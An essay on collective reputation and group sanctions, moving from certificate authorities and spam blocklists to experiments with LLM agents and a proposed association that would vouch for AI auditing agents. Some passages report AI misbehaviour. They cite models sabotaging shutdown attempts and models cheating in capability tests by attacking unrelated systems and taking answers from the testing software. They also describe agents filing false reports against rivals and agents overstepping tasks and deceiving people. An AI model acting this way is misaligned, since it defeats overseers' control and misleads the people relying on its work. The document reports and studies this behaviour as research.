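Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory* describes a database of 1,690 incidents at certificate authorities between 2014 and 2025. The share involving faulty certificates shrank, while the share involving governance failures, such as missing a reporting deadline or breaking the authority's own written policy, grew from 21 percent in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025. A late report is less dangerous than a forged certificate, but these shares don't show whether the number of dangerous mistakes fell. Wilson (2026), in *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*, looked at 141 reports and similarly found mostly inaccurate disclosures and rules that authorities hadn't fully built into their software, with little sign of recklessness.

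It's hard to know how much of this is due to the threat of expulsion, because there is no comparable group of authorities that never faced it. The threat didn't deter everyone. Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (May 2025) that Chrome would drop two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, over a pattern of behaviour in the previous year, during which Google had expelled Entrust.

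Expulsion removes persistent offenders, but slowly. The database covers 16 cases in which browser or operating system makers withdrew their trust, and the median time from the first incident to that decision was 3.2 years. In 10 of the 16, a pattern of earlier incidents was already on the public record.

The authorities discovered only 9 percent of the incidents, although they had full access to their own systems. The organisations that run the lists of trusted authorities found 52 percent, and outsiders' automated tools found 14 percent. An auditors' association that relied on its own inspections might also miss a great deal. If the client agreed, the association could publish each audit report and the code after the client had fixed the faults, so that outsiders could check them.

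### The websites and programs caught in between

The websites that had bought certificates from Entrust hadn't broken any rules, but they all had to switch, which for most was only a nuisance. The greater danger came from other software that copies Mozilla's list. Ayer warned in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that much of this software couldn't handle Mozilla's cut-off date. Most of it would still accept new Entrust certificates, and some would reject old ones that were supposed to keep working.

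Something similar had already happened with Symantec, once the largest authority. In 2020 Mozilla changed its shared list to stop trusting Symantec's newer certificates but keep trusting older ones. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, could only trust an authority completely or not at all, so it removed nearly all Symantec entries. Ma and colleagues report that this broke so many users' programs that Debian had to put the entries back.

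AI marketplaces that copied one another's blacklists could easily block more of an association's members than the original marketplace did. For example, a marketplace might suspend an association's new members but let its old ones finish the audits they have begun. If another marketplace copied only the association's name, it would block all of its members.

### When a spammer's neighbours can't send email

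A mail server can check the numerical address of the computer sending it a message against a blocklist before accepting anything. Spammers get around this by moving to new addresses. They have to rent those addresses, usually from a hosting company or internet provider, which can close their accounts.

Spamhaus runs one of the best-known blocklists, with 30,000 to 40,000 listings at a time. When it lists an address, it notifies the provider, and only the provider can ask for the listing to end. If the provider ignores the notice for a long time, or claims to have removed a spammer who keeps coming back, Spamhaus may extend the listing to the provider's own computers, to a wider range of its addresses or to its whole network. Spamhaus (2024) describes this as a last resort that it rarely uses.

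Suppose a provider has 1,000 ordinary customers who pay $50 a month each, and a spammer who pays $2,000 a month. If a listing of the whole network would drive away one ordinary customer in ten, keeping the spammer's $2,000 would lose the provider $5,000 a month, so it closes the account. But a provider that rents mainly to spammers has few ordinary customers to lose and may keep the spammers' accounts open. As in Tirole's model of the poorly regarded firm, the threat has the least effect on the groups that behave worst.

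There seems to be no good measure of how much providers have improved under this pressure, but some evidence suggests that they fear it, perhaps too much. Satchell (2019), in *Elad Cohen, show us!*, quotes a complaint that the hosting company FDCServers stopped carrying any range of addresses on Spamhaus's list, whatever the reason, because it feared Spamhaus would list all of its addresses. The complaint came from one side of a dispute and may be unfair to both companies. But an association of auditors that feared for its reputation could well likewise expel members as soon as a client accused them.

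Innocent customers suffer most when a blocklist skips the earlier steps. UCEPROTECT's Level 3 list covers entire networks, and UCEPROTECT itself warns on its website of "collateral damage to innocent users" (HetrixTools, 2021). These customers can't reliably send mail to anyone who blocks everything on the list, and they can do little except complain to their provider or leave it.

UCEPROTECT recommends a gentler use of the list, in which a match adds, for example, two points to a message's spam score and the mail system marks the message as spam only at five or more. An innocent customer's mail then gets through unless something else about it looks suspicious. A client could treat an association's bad record the same way, as one reason for caution that a member's own good record can outweigh.

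Most large mail providers apparently don't block messages because of UCEPROTECT's Level 3 list, so a listing usually does little harm, according to Suped's *Is UCEPROTECT L3 a blacklist worth worrying about for email deliverability*. This is fairly weak evidence because Suped sells email services. If it's right, the list has lost most of its influence by being so broad, since the people who run mail servers decide how much weight to give a blocklist.

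### Instant punishment by a few large companies

Group membership is often easier to establish online than it was in medieval courts, which struggled to determine who belonged to which town. A Fediverse user's name includes their server, and a certificate carries the digital signature of the authority that issued it. Public records can show who rents a range of internet addresses, and according to Spamhaus, the North American registry requires providers to identify customers who hold eight or more addresses. An auditing agent could carry its association's signature, which a purchasing agent could check almost instantly, though the association would still have to guard against agents returning under new identities.

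Computers also carry out the punishment. News of a dishonest trader had to travel by letter, and every merchant who heard it had to decide whether to act. Once Google changes Chrome's list, hundreds of millions of browsers apply the change without anyone deciding again. People still take a long time to decide whom to punish, as the 3.2 years show. AI purchasing agents could stop hiring from an association within minutes of a change to a shared list, which would be useful after a theft but disastrous if the change were a mistake. Except in an emergency, a marketplace should give notice first, as the browser makers did.

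This speed depends on a few organisations that decide for everyone else. Ma and colleagues found that nearly all the software they studied took its list of authorities from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla. Google has since started its own list for Chrome, which has 78 percent of the browser market according to Unmitigated Risk, so it could seriously damage Entrust without anyone else's agreement. In the Fediverse, by contrast, hundreds of administrators make their own decisions, and a server that one of them blocks can still communicate with the others.

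Large gatekeepers aren't necessarily attentive. Microsoft trusts more certificates from authorities than any other browser or operating-system maker, but it made no recorded comments on governance in the public discussions of 1,690 incidents. Mozilla took part in discussing 79 percent of incidents in 2017 but only 8 percent in 2025, when Google took part in 18 percent. The number of incidents roughly doubled over that period.

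The organizations that punish these groups don't answer to them. Google reserves the right to remove a certificate authority at its sole discretion, and Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* describes removal from its list as Spamhaus' decision alone. Mozilla at least discussed Entrust's case in public, where anyone could read the evidence and Entrust could reply. A marketplace where most clients hire auditors would have as much power over an association as Google has over a certificate authority. It could make a careless association take its members' mistakes seriously, but it could also ruin a good one that undercut the marketplace's own auditors. An association should therefore be able to appeal to someone who doesn't work for the marketplace.

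## Do AI agents respond to groups as people do?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people deciding whom to trust and whom to punish. In a market for AI auditors, an AI agent buying for the client might make those decisions, and it may not treat groups as a person would. This matters because buyers put pressure on an association only if one member's conduct affects how they treat the rest. Researchers have begun to test agents on this, mostly in simple games played for points.

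### Blue team and gold team

For *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) ran about 4,400 small societies of agents, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the basic version, Chen split eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a log of what it gave and received. Chen then gave each agent separate decisions that differed in only one respect, such as whether the agent could see the log or the group names.

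Favouritism here means the points an agent gives to a member of its own group minus those it gives to an outsider. In earlier studies, agents strongly favoured their own group as soon as they saw a label, but they were dividing points they couldn't keep. When Chen let them keep points, the median effect of the label alone fell from about 6 points to about 2 in the twelve models that had shown it.

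The log of earlier rounds mattered more. Once giving had a cost, seeing the log added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect extended to strangers who had a group's label but had taken no part in those rounds. These agents judged an unknown member by what they had seen its group do, as collective reputation requires.

Chen then replaced the real logs with invented ones to find out what the agents were learning from them. The table shows favouritism in points, and a negative number means the agent preferred the outsider.

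| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split equally | The agent's own group favoured the other | Groups favoured themselves, but this member was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

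Every model preferred the outsider after seeing its own group favour the other group. The agents seem to copy what their group does and to have little fixed loyalty to it. When a person's record conflicted with their group's, the 11 stronger OpenAI models relied on the person's record and the four smallest relied on the group's. Tirole similarly argued that a group's reputation matters only while buyers know too little about the individual.

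Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points evenly in the live rounds, so they never saw any favouritism to copy. When shown an invented log of others favouring their own group, Astra and Sonnet readily did the same, while Opus mostly declined. An association whose agents used Astra or Sonnet might judge complaints impartially until its members saw others treating their colleagues leniently.

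### When only the culprit pays

In another of Chen's tests, a member of the agent's group was caught cheating. Agents on all 15 OpenAI models reported less pride in their group. On 14 of the models, at least 96 percent of agents gave up a point to disavow the cheater publicly, and they gave the cheater almost nothing afterwards. But their favouritism towards the group's other members changed by less than one point on 14 of the 15 models.

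This is fair to the innocent members, but it would weaken any scheme that relies on collective sanctions. In an earlier example, expelling a careless auditor cost an association 30 in dues, while protecting it carried a one-in-four chance of losing business worth 60. If purchasing agents who discovered the bad work dropped only the culprit, the association would risk losing only the culprit's dues. Its expected loss would be 7.5, down from 15, and it would have even less reason to expel the auditor. The scheme would need another way to make members share the loss, such as a compensation fund or an explicit instruction to purchasing agents to mark down the whole association.

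Outside buyers may be less forgiving than the members Chen tested, because some models were 1 to 4.3 points more lenient towards a cheat from their own group than towards one from the other group. Chen also suggests that agents infer a group's norms from repeated behaviour, whereas a single act changes an individual's reputation. If so, a purchasing agent could overlook one careless auditor but still turn against the auditors' association after ten.

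The group's attitude affected how members treated a cheat. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share of agents who paid to disavow it fell to 44 percent on GPT-4.1, 42 percent on GPT-4o and 8 percent on o3. GPT-5.6 Terra normally gave a cheat nothing, but it gave 5.6 points to one who had shared the winnings with the group. Members of an association might likewise keep quiet about misconduct that benefits them.

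### Betrayal, reprimands and leaving

Agents gave less support to their own group when it went along with members who targeted them. In this test, two members of the agent's group targeted it for five rounds, and the others went along with them. On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave much less to those other members as well, usually keeping 8 or 9 of its 10 points.

Chen compared four responses to the betrayal. Fifteen rounds later, GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism towards its group was 2.3 points when nobody did anything, 6.1 when the culprits apologised, 6.9 when they returned the points, and 9.3 when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. A reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models, but the stronger models still gave the culprits almost nothing.

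*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) offers the explanation that a sanction influences behaviour largely by showing everyone who hears of it what the group considers normal. An association might therefore keep its members' trust by publishing its disciplinary decisions. But Chen's groups lost nothing by issuing a reprimand. If agents react this strongly to words, an association could also reassure them with stern announcements without ever expelling anyone.

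Chen's agents rarely changed groups without a strong reason. Of 2,304 free offers to move, agents on eight models accepted none, and agents on six others accepted at most 10 percent. A personal invitation from a richer group attracted 93 percent of agents on GPT-4o and all of them on GPT-4o mini, but almost none on several stronger models. But after a betrayal, at least 92 percent of agents on 14 models gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave. In a real association, the operator would probably decide whether to leave.

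Newcomers had to earn acceptance, much as they do in Friedman and Resnick's model. When agents chose between an established member and a newcomer, those running on 11 of the 15 AI models gave the established member about 9 points and the newcomer about 1.

### Reputation works best when it pays

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on individual reputations. The researchers built a system called RepuNet for 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, scores the partner from −1 to 1 and decides whether to deal with it again. The agent can also gossip about the partner to others.

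The agents played three games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which players choose between cooperating and cheating, as they do in Friedman and Resnick's model. The others were a voluntary energy-saving programme and an investment game in which one agent could break its promise to share the returns.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
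| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The figures are rates of cooperation in the last five rounds. Recorded reputations accounted for most of the effect on cooperation, and gossip added little. In the energy-saving game, about 90 percent of the gossip was positive, so an association that relied on gossip might hear of very few bad audits.

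GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and models trained to reason at length may behave differently. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had agents choose in each round between a group without sanctions and one whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. According to *PAVE* (2026), reasoning models systematically chose the group without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o joined the other group and cooperated. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) puts contributions to the common pool at 27 to 63 percent for the reasoning models and 69 to 94 percent for the others. So an accountable group may fail to attract the agents that most need watching, unless clients pay its members more.

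Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, argue that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives, not inherently less cooperative. In their main game, an agent can give up some of its own payoff to help a partner it will never meet again. In theory, self-interested agents can sustain cooperation if the game has no fixed end, news of their conduct spreads, and their discount factor is at least what the helper gives up divided by what the partner gains. If the helper gives up 1 and the partner gains 4, the discount factor must be at least 0.25.

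None of the four reasoning models in the experiment ever helped without gossip. When recipients could post public comments about how others had treated them, the models helped 69 to 100 percent of the time. They mostly stopped helping when the game had a known end. Two agents that falsely praised each other and slandered everyone else usually ended up worse off than the honest agents, who compared the gossip with their own experience. An auditor's client would find it harder to make that comparison, because bad audits are discovered late.

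*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, all of which cheated in games played only once, and compared several remedies. Repeated play helped, but cooperation fell sharply when agents kept changing partners, even though they could see each new partner's history. Contracts that set payments between agents based on their actions worked better, as did a trusted mediator that made choices for agents that delegated to it. So for agents dealing with strangers, an association that guarantees compensation may be more useful than one that only publishes records.

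### Do penalties change what agents do?

People often cooperate more when they can punish free riders. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared human players with agents running on Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, in a game like Chapkovski's but with four players. Each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the group gains 0.6. When players could pay to punish others, people contributed about 12 tokens more, but the agents contributed slightly less.

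Other models use punishment in different ways. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents punished sparingly and did somewhat better as a result, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. In another experiment, researchers told agents to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost all the agents cheated, and those that punished cheating were punished themselves.

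Agents may prefer to leave enforcement to someone else. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules to adopt. The agents suggested many penalties for an overseer to impose, but never proposed that one agent should accept a loss to punish another. An association with a paid inspector would suit such agents better than one that relied on members to punish one another.

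*Guardrails Between Agents* also tested penalties, in a simulated town of ten Grok agents with an honest referee. Victims and witnesses could report crimes, and a proven report brought an immediate sanction. When the referee relied on witnesses, it upheld 42 percent of reports, and the agents committed 154 crimes in five runs. When it had a signed record of every action, it upheld 92 percent, and the agents committed 118 crimes.

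Better proof may have deterred some agents, but sanctions hardly affected the worst offender, an agent called Anchor, which committed 86 percent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. A sanctioned agent typically committed another crime within one simulated hour. The offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Anchor had been instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", and it treated being reported as more conflict. No sanction in the game could change those instructions, but a real operator could, and might do so if the penalties cost it money.

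### False reports about rivals

An association that relies on its members to report one another gives them a way to harm competitors. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this in three simulated businesses, where agents marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbots or fished in a shared lake. Half of the agents were well behaved. In one version, the researchers had trained the other half on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which involved reporting rivals.

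At first, any report removed the accused agent from the game. The badly trained agents filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot businesses, where removing any competitor helped them. Good agents were removed there almost as fast as bad ones. On the lake, these agents mostly reported real offenders, because overfishing left fewer fish for everyone. This supports one of the main arguments for a shared loss, since even untrustworthy agents mostly reported accurately when the misconduct hurt them. But agents told to win at all costs filed many false reports on the lake too.

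The most dependable remedy was to give each reporter a reliability score, which falls faster with every false report:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of reports that proved true, f is the number that proved false, and k sets the severity of the penalty. Everyone starts with a score of 0.67. If k is 3, the first false report lowers the score to 0.33 and the second to 0.17. An agent can't make up for false reports with accurate ones, because after ten of each its score would be only 0.07. If the penalty didn't grow with each false report, the score would be 0.28. The system gives less weight to reports from low-scoring agents when it decides whether to investigate.

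This method came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of business and type of bad agent. Removing any agent whose report failed the check worked better against agents explicitly told to abuse the system, but it also punished honest mistakes. An auditors' association could use similar scores if someone could check the reports. Ye and Steinhardt used another language model to check them, and a clever dishonest agent might learn to fool it.

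### Points are not income

Models often detect that they are in an experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), updated in September 2026, reviews 576 studies of simulated societies and finds that 91.1 percent break at least one of six principles of sound design. Given the studies' instructions, six recent models identified what the researchers were testing in 65.2 percent of cases. Most of the models missed the purpose of only 10.5 percent of the games about public goods and shared resources. When the reviewers repeated five well-known experiments under stricter conditions, the original results often disappeared or reversed.

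The review is mainly about whether simulated societies behave like human ones, and we can learn about AI agents from an experiment that doesn't resemble human society. But a model that recognises a famous game may play it as the textbooks describe, and a purchasing agent looking for an auditor wouldn't get the same cue.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that agents that seemed to develop shared conventions in an experiment might have been reproducing known results from their training data. A *Reply* (2025) from the original researchers answers that such contamination is a real concern but doesn't rule out genuine group dynamics. Chen's invented logs are good evidence for the reply, because an agent reciting the standard theory of group bias wouldn't favour outsiders after seeing its own group favour them.

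Small changes in wording can also alter the results. When Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose, the effect of the log on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero. Nine stronger models showed the effect under every wording, so the findings about them are more reliable.

However, points are a poor substitute for income. *In Search of Machine Normativity* notes that experimenters often tell agents to maximise their score, while a firm might tell its purchasing agent only to "get a good deal", and the agent may also try to help the supplier. None of these games has an operator who could lose real money, install a better model or replace a disgraced agent with a new one. The games can therefore show how an agent reacts to a reprimand, but not whether an operator would pay for more careful audits to avoid one.

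### The same agents under different rules

Törnberg, who is sceptical of many simulated societies, proposes a more useful experiment in which researchers run matched populations of agents, with the same models, tasks and resources, under different rules. Human institutions are hard to compare this way because their members and histories differ as well as their rules. With AI agents, researchers could change one rule at a time, then combine rules to see whether they strengthen or undermine one another.

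He would measure what a population accomplishes separately from whether it stays within the limits people have set, since a rule could improve one and worsen the other. Researchers would also watch for unplanned behaviour, such as agents trading favourable reviews or manipulating their identities. The researchers would try to break the rules themselves, too.

Törnberg's example is MoltJournal, a scientific journal he designed and runs for AI research agents. Operators earn credits when their agents review other work adequately, and spend them to submit papers. The journal also keeps a public log of decisions. Törnberg warns that the credits could encourage superficial reviews, and suggests reviewing the reviews.

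A similar experiment could test the auditors' association. Researchers could give matched populations of auditing agents programs with known faults. Agents in the first population would have only individual records. Those in the second would also belong to groups with inspections, and those in the third would, in addition, share a loss when a member of their group missed a fault it should have found. Comparing the last two would show whether the shared loss adds anything to inspections. The Philippine microcredit trials give some reason to doubt that it does. Each version would need many runs, because five runs under identical rules in *Guardrails Between Agents* produced from 2 to 123 crimes. To learn about operators too, the researchers would have to recruit real ones, pay them according to their agents' results, and let them change their agents or start again under new names.

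## Who would be the member, and how would the group work?

In most of the experiments, each agent is a single player that keeps its name from round to round. An agent working as a code auditor may instead start twelve copies of itself, give each a part of the code, merge their findings into one report and shut them all down within the hour. Next month, an agent with the same name may run on a different model. An association has to decide what counts as its member, such as a copy, the model or the name, before it can charge or expel anyone.

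*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out a swarm of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

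### Four candidates for membership

| | Does it last? | Can others identify it? | Can it pay? | Would a penalty change its conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | Often only minutes or hours | Only from good logs | No | Hardly |
| Agent identity | As long as the operator keeps it | Yes, by a digital key | Only from money set aside for it | Mostly through its operator |
| Model | Months or years | Hard to verify from outside | No, though its developer could | Only if the developer retrains it |
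| Operator | Usually years | Yes, after a legal check | Yes, up to what it owns | Usually |

Suppose the seventh of the twelve copies skipped its share of the code. It stopped running when the report went out, so no one can dismiss it. Reid and colleagues conclude that dismissal and liability don't deter agents the way they deter employees. A model may not treat the end of one copy as a loss. Arbel and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Those models resisted more often when the researchers told them the machine held their only copy.

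Clients see and rate an agent identity, which is a lasting name with a digital key. But an operator can attach that name to any model, and the choice of model may be a better predictor of conduct than the name.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to CyberScoop, the cheating included attacks on unrelated systems and attempts to get the answers from the testing software. The researchers suspect that training and alignment methods cause the cheating. If so, an agent may become more or less honest when its operator changes the model.

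Suppose an auditing agent runs on a model that hardly ever cheats and earns a clean record over a hundred jobs. Its operator then moves it to a model that cheats in half of its jobs. The agent would keep its name and rating. The operator's instructions and checks might prevent some of the cheating, but a client could learn very little about the agent's next audit from its old record.

In the institute's tests, a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, so clients couldn't solve this by insisting on the most capable model. The models also didn't acknowledge that they were cheating, so an association would learn little by asking an auditor what it had done.

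A model would make a poor member because it has no money, and expelling it would punish every operator that used it, including those that had caught and corrected its mistakes.

The operator is the best choice for the member because it can pay, lasts over time, and can replace a bad model. The law already tends to hold the operator responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument.

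The operator would sign the rules, but the association still needs to know about the operator's agents, their models and their copies. Each agent would carry proof of membership under its own name, the association's files would record which model it uses, and the logs would show what each copy did. Before changing an agent's model, the operator would have to tell the association, and the agent would take the entrance test again.

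### A company that AI agents run

Arbel and colleagues doubt that holding operators responsible will be enough, because people can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. They distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects an agent's actions to a human who can answer for them. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with consistent goals, so that a penalty can affect what it does.

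They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, no punishment will restrain Betty. If the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them succeeds, punishing one achieves nothing, and the law has to treat them as a single wrongdoer. It is hard to tell from outside which case applies to a group of copies of an AI agent.

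Their solution is an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, and its owners must disclose who they are. An AI manager holds the company's secret digital key. The law would count an action as the company's only if an agent signed it with that key or with a limited permission from the manager. One copy of an agent might be allowed to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100. Strangers could check the signature and its limits against a public registry in a fraction of a second.

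This would solve the problem of thin identity fairly well. The payments company could find out which A-corp had signed the audit and who owned it, no matter how many copies had done the work or whether they still existed.

The argument about thick identity is bolder. Agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so an AI manager should guard the company's assets, avoid lawsuits, and give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals. Managers that choose badly will bankrupt their companies. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like coherent agents that respond to fines, even if nobody understands what goes on inside them.

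This works only where misconduct costs money. Most faults that a careless auditor misses never come to light, so an A-corp that skimped on its audits could outgrow an honest one. It's also unclear whether an agent with a report to finish today would care about the company's bank balance next year. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents already adjust their plans to costs and obstacles. But in the simulated town described earlier, the agent Anchor kept committing crimes through 54 sanctions. An association would be safer relying on the owner's fear of losing money than on any caution from the agent.

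The owner also has limited reason to fear losses, because Arbel and colleagues would give owners limited liability. An A-corp with $5,000 in the bank could cause a loss of $250,000, and its owner would normally lose only the $5,000. Courts can make owners pay if they left a company with too little money, but the victim has to sue first. Arbel and colleagues argue that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps, and they are willing to drop it if it works badly.

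They think the law should eventually require an A-corp for any AI agent that takes significant actions in public. Some clients would rather not know whom they are dealing with, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with anyone. The legal change might not be very large, since Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves through software. An association could admit A-corps as members if it required enough capital and counted all of one owner's A-corps together. Otherwise, an owner could register a new A-corp after each expulsion.

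### Joining, and proving it

Suppose the association of forty operators exists and the payments company hires one of their agents in March. Reid and colleagues would call this federated governance, since separate organisations accept shared rules. Their August 2026 report for the Australian government distinguishes what each organisation can do alone from what the organisations have to build together.

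The operator had applied in January. The association checked the operator's company registration, tested its agent on code with known faults, recorded the agent's model and took a deposit of $50,000. It then issued a digital membership card, which is a signed statement that the holder of a certain key belongs to a member in good standing. When the purchasing agent asks for proof, the auditor signs a fresh message with its secret key, which an impostor without the key couldn't do.

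The technical standards for such cards are mature, according to Reid and colleagues, and anyone can already list an agent in the ERC-8004 registries. But no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled by giving websites free, automatic certificates.

*Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it, so a working card wouldn't be enough. The association could require each operator to sign a contract accepting responsibility. It could withhold the operator's name from clients unless the law required disclosure, as a bank does with a cardholder's name in Arbel and colleagues' comparison.

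*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes similar checks for a whole economy of agents on a public blockchain. An AI clerk called the Registrar ties each agent to a human owner. Agents write the rules for particular jobs, software carries them out, and humans judge what went wrong. The agents can set budgets and deadlines, but only humans can change the rules for evaluating them, such as the minimum stake. Ruan and Zhang assume that if most owners are reasonable and keep their own agents in line, the agents will behave well as a group. To test this, they designed an experiment with 50 to 1,000 agents sharing a common pool of resources.

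The design also depends on the Registrar and three other AI clerks being trustworthy, and it leaves safeguards against bad clerks to later work. The association would have the same problem with whoever ran its admissions.

### A complaint about the audit

The auditor delivers its report in March. In July, thieves exploit a fault that the report didn't mention and take $250,000 from the payments company's customers.

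Proving what happened depends on the logs. Reid and colleagues suggest that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions. The signature commits the operator to the record but doesn't show that the record is true. In AgentCity, agents must put their evidence on record before anyone evaluates the work, so that they can't invent a better account later. The association could similarly require the auditor to submit a digital fingerprint of its log with the report. The operator could keep the log private, since it contains the client's secret code, but if anyone changed the log later, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

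This doesn't stop an operator from writing a false log in the first place. AgentCity's public records show which services worked together, but Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that they don't show what happened inside each one. Showing that would require running the services on special hardware that can confirm which program it is running.

In August the payments company files its complaint, with the report and proof of payment. The association has to establish what the auditor promised, which may not be obvious. Reid and colleagues give the example of two agents that exchange an order for coffee with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier means 18 crates on 3 July. A client and an auditor could as easily disagree about what a "full review" means. The association's rules might define the term as opening every file and testing every function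 that moves money.

Three people who don't sell audits decide the case. They find that the log matches its fingerprint and that the auditor never opened the file with the fault in it. Software could have checked both facts. It's harder to judge whether a careful auditor would have found the fault, so the panel gives the original code to five other members' agents without telling them why, and four of them find the fault. The panel upholds the complaint and awards $200,000, four fifths of the loss, because even a careful auditor might have missed it.

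*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes that independent checkers verify an agent's work before anyone releases it or takes an irreversible step. Disputes would go to a judicial body that runs on blockchain software. Checking in advance makes sense for a large payment, but checking every audit properly would take about as much work as redoing it. Ruan acknowledges that more theory is needed to explain when everyone involved would accept such a body's decisions. For now, the association would do better with human arbitrators, whom a contract can already name.

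Human judges are slow, though. If each of the forty operators sold 200 audits a year and 1 percent of those audits led to complaints, the panel would have 80 cases a year. The association could settle small claims by fixed rules, such as an automatic refund for an unopened file, and keep the panel for large ones.

The association pays the $200,000 from its common fund within a month. It then takes the operator's $50,000 deposit and demands the other $150,000 from the operator. Lawyers' client protection funds already pay victims this way, though usually only for theft. Software can seize a deposit held on a blockchain in seconds, but it can't collect $150,000 from an unwilling company in another country. For that, the association would need a contract that courts there would enforce.

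### Suspension, appeal and expulsion

The association also suspends the operator and all of its agents until they pass the entrance test again. In an emergency, such as a theft in progress, the association shouldn't wait for the panel. AgentCity's software can freeze suspect work automatically, even if the human judges fail to act.

Suspensions are hard to communicate because, as Reid and colleagues explain, there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check an agent's credential that it's no longer valid. Current systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which doesn't suit agents that run for a long time. If the association's cards lasted a day, a suspended auditor could still pass as a member for up to a day.

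Clients would also have to check an auditor's membership more than once. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company cuts its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 in the middle of a negotiation. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. A client that checks membership only on the day it hires the auditor could likewise miss a later change.

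The association then sends its decision to other groups, with the evidence but without the client's code, and says that the operator may appeal. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both overstepped their task and tried to deceive someone. Such a list helps researchers, but another association needs to know about particular operators. Reid and colleagues note that companies discover many subtler failures internally, and that concern for their reputations discourages them from reporting failures publicly. Associations would need a common format for their notices and a rule that whoever sends a notice must also send any correction.

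The operator appeals to an outside arbitrator and says the client had agreed to leave the file out. The client's signed messages contain no such agreement. The arbitrator also asks for the operator's bills from its model provider, which are harder to fake than the operator's own log. The bills show that the operator moved the auditor to a cheaper model in February without telling the association.

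The association expels the operator because it hid the change of model, which made its entrance test meaningless. Missing one file might have been an accident. The association also cancels the membership cards of all the operator's agents and turns away any other company with the same owner. If the operator had won its appeal, the association should have restored its membership, corrected the notices and compensated it for the lost business.

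Under this procedure, the owner could still ask a friend to apply in his place. Catching that requires finding out who really controls and finances a company, which governments do better than private associations.

### How large should the fund be?

Suppose each operator has a 5 percent chance each year of causing one $200,000 payout, and that one operator's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The average annual cost is $10,000 per member in a group of any size, but a small group needs much larger reserves per member to get through a bad year.

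| Members | Reserve per member to cover 99 years in 100 | Cost of one payout, shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| 40 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| 400 | $15,500 | $500 |

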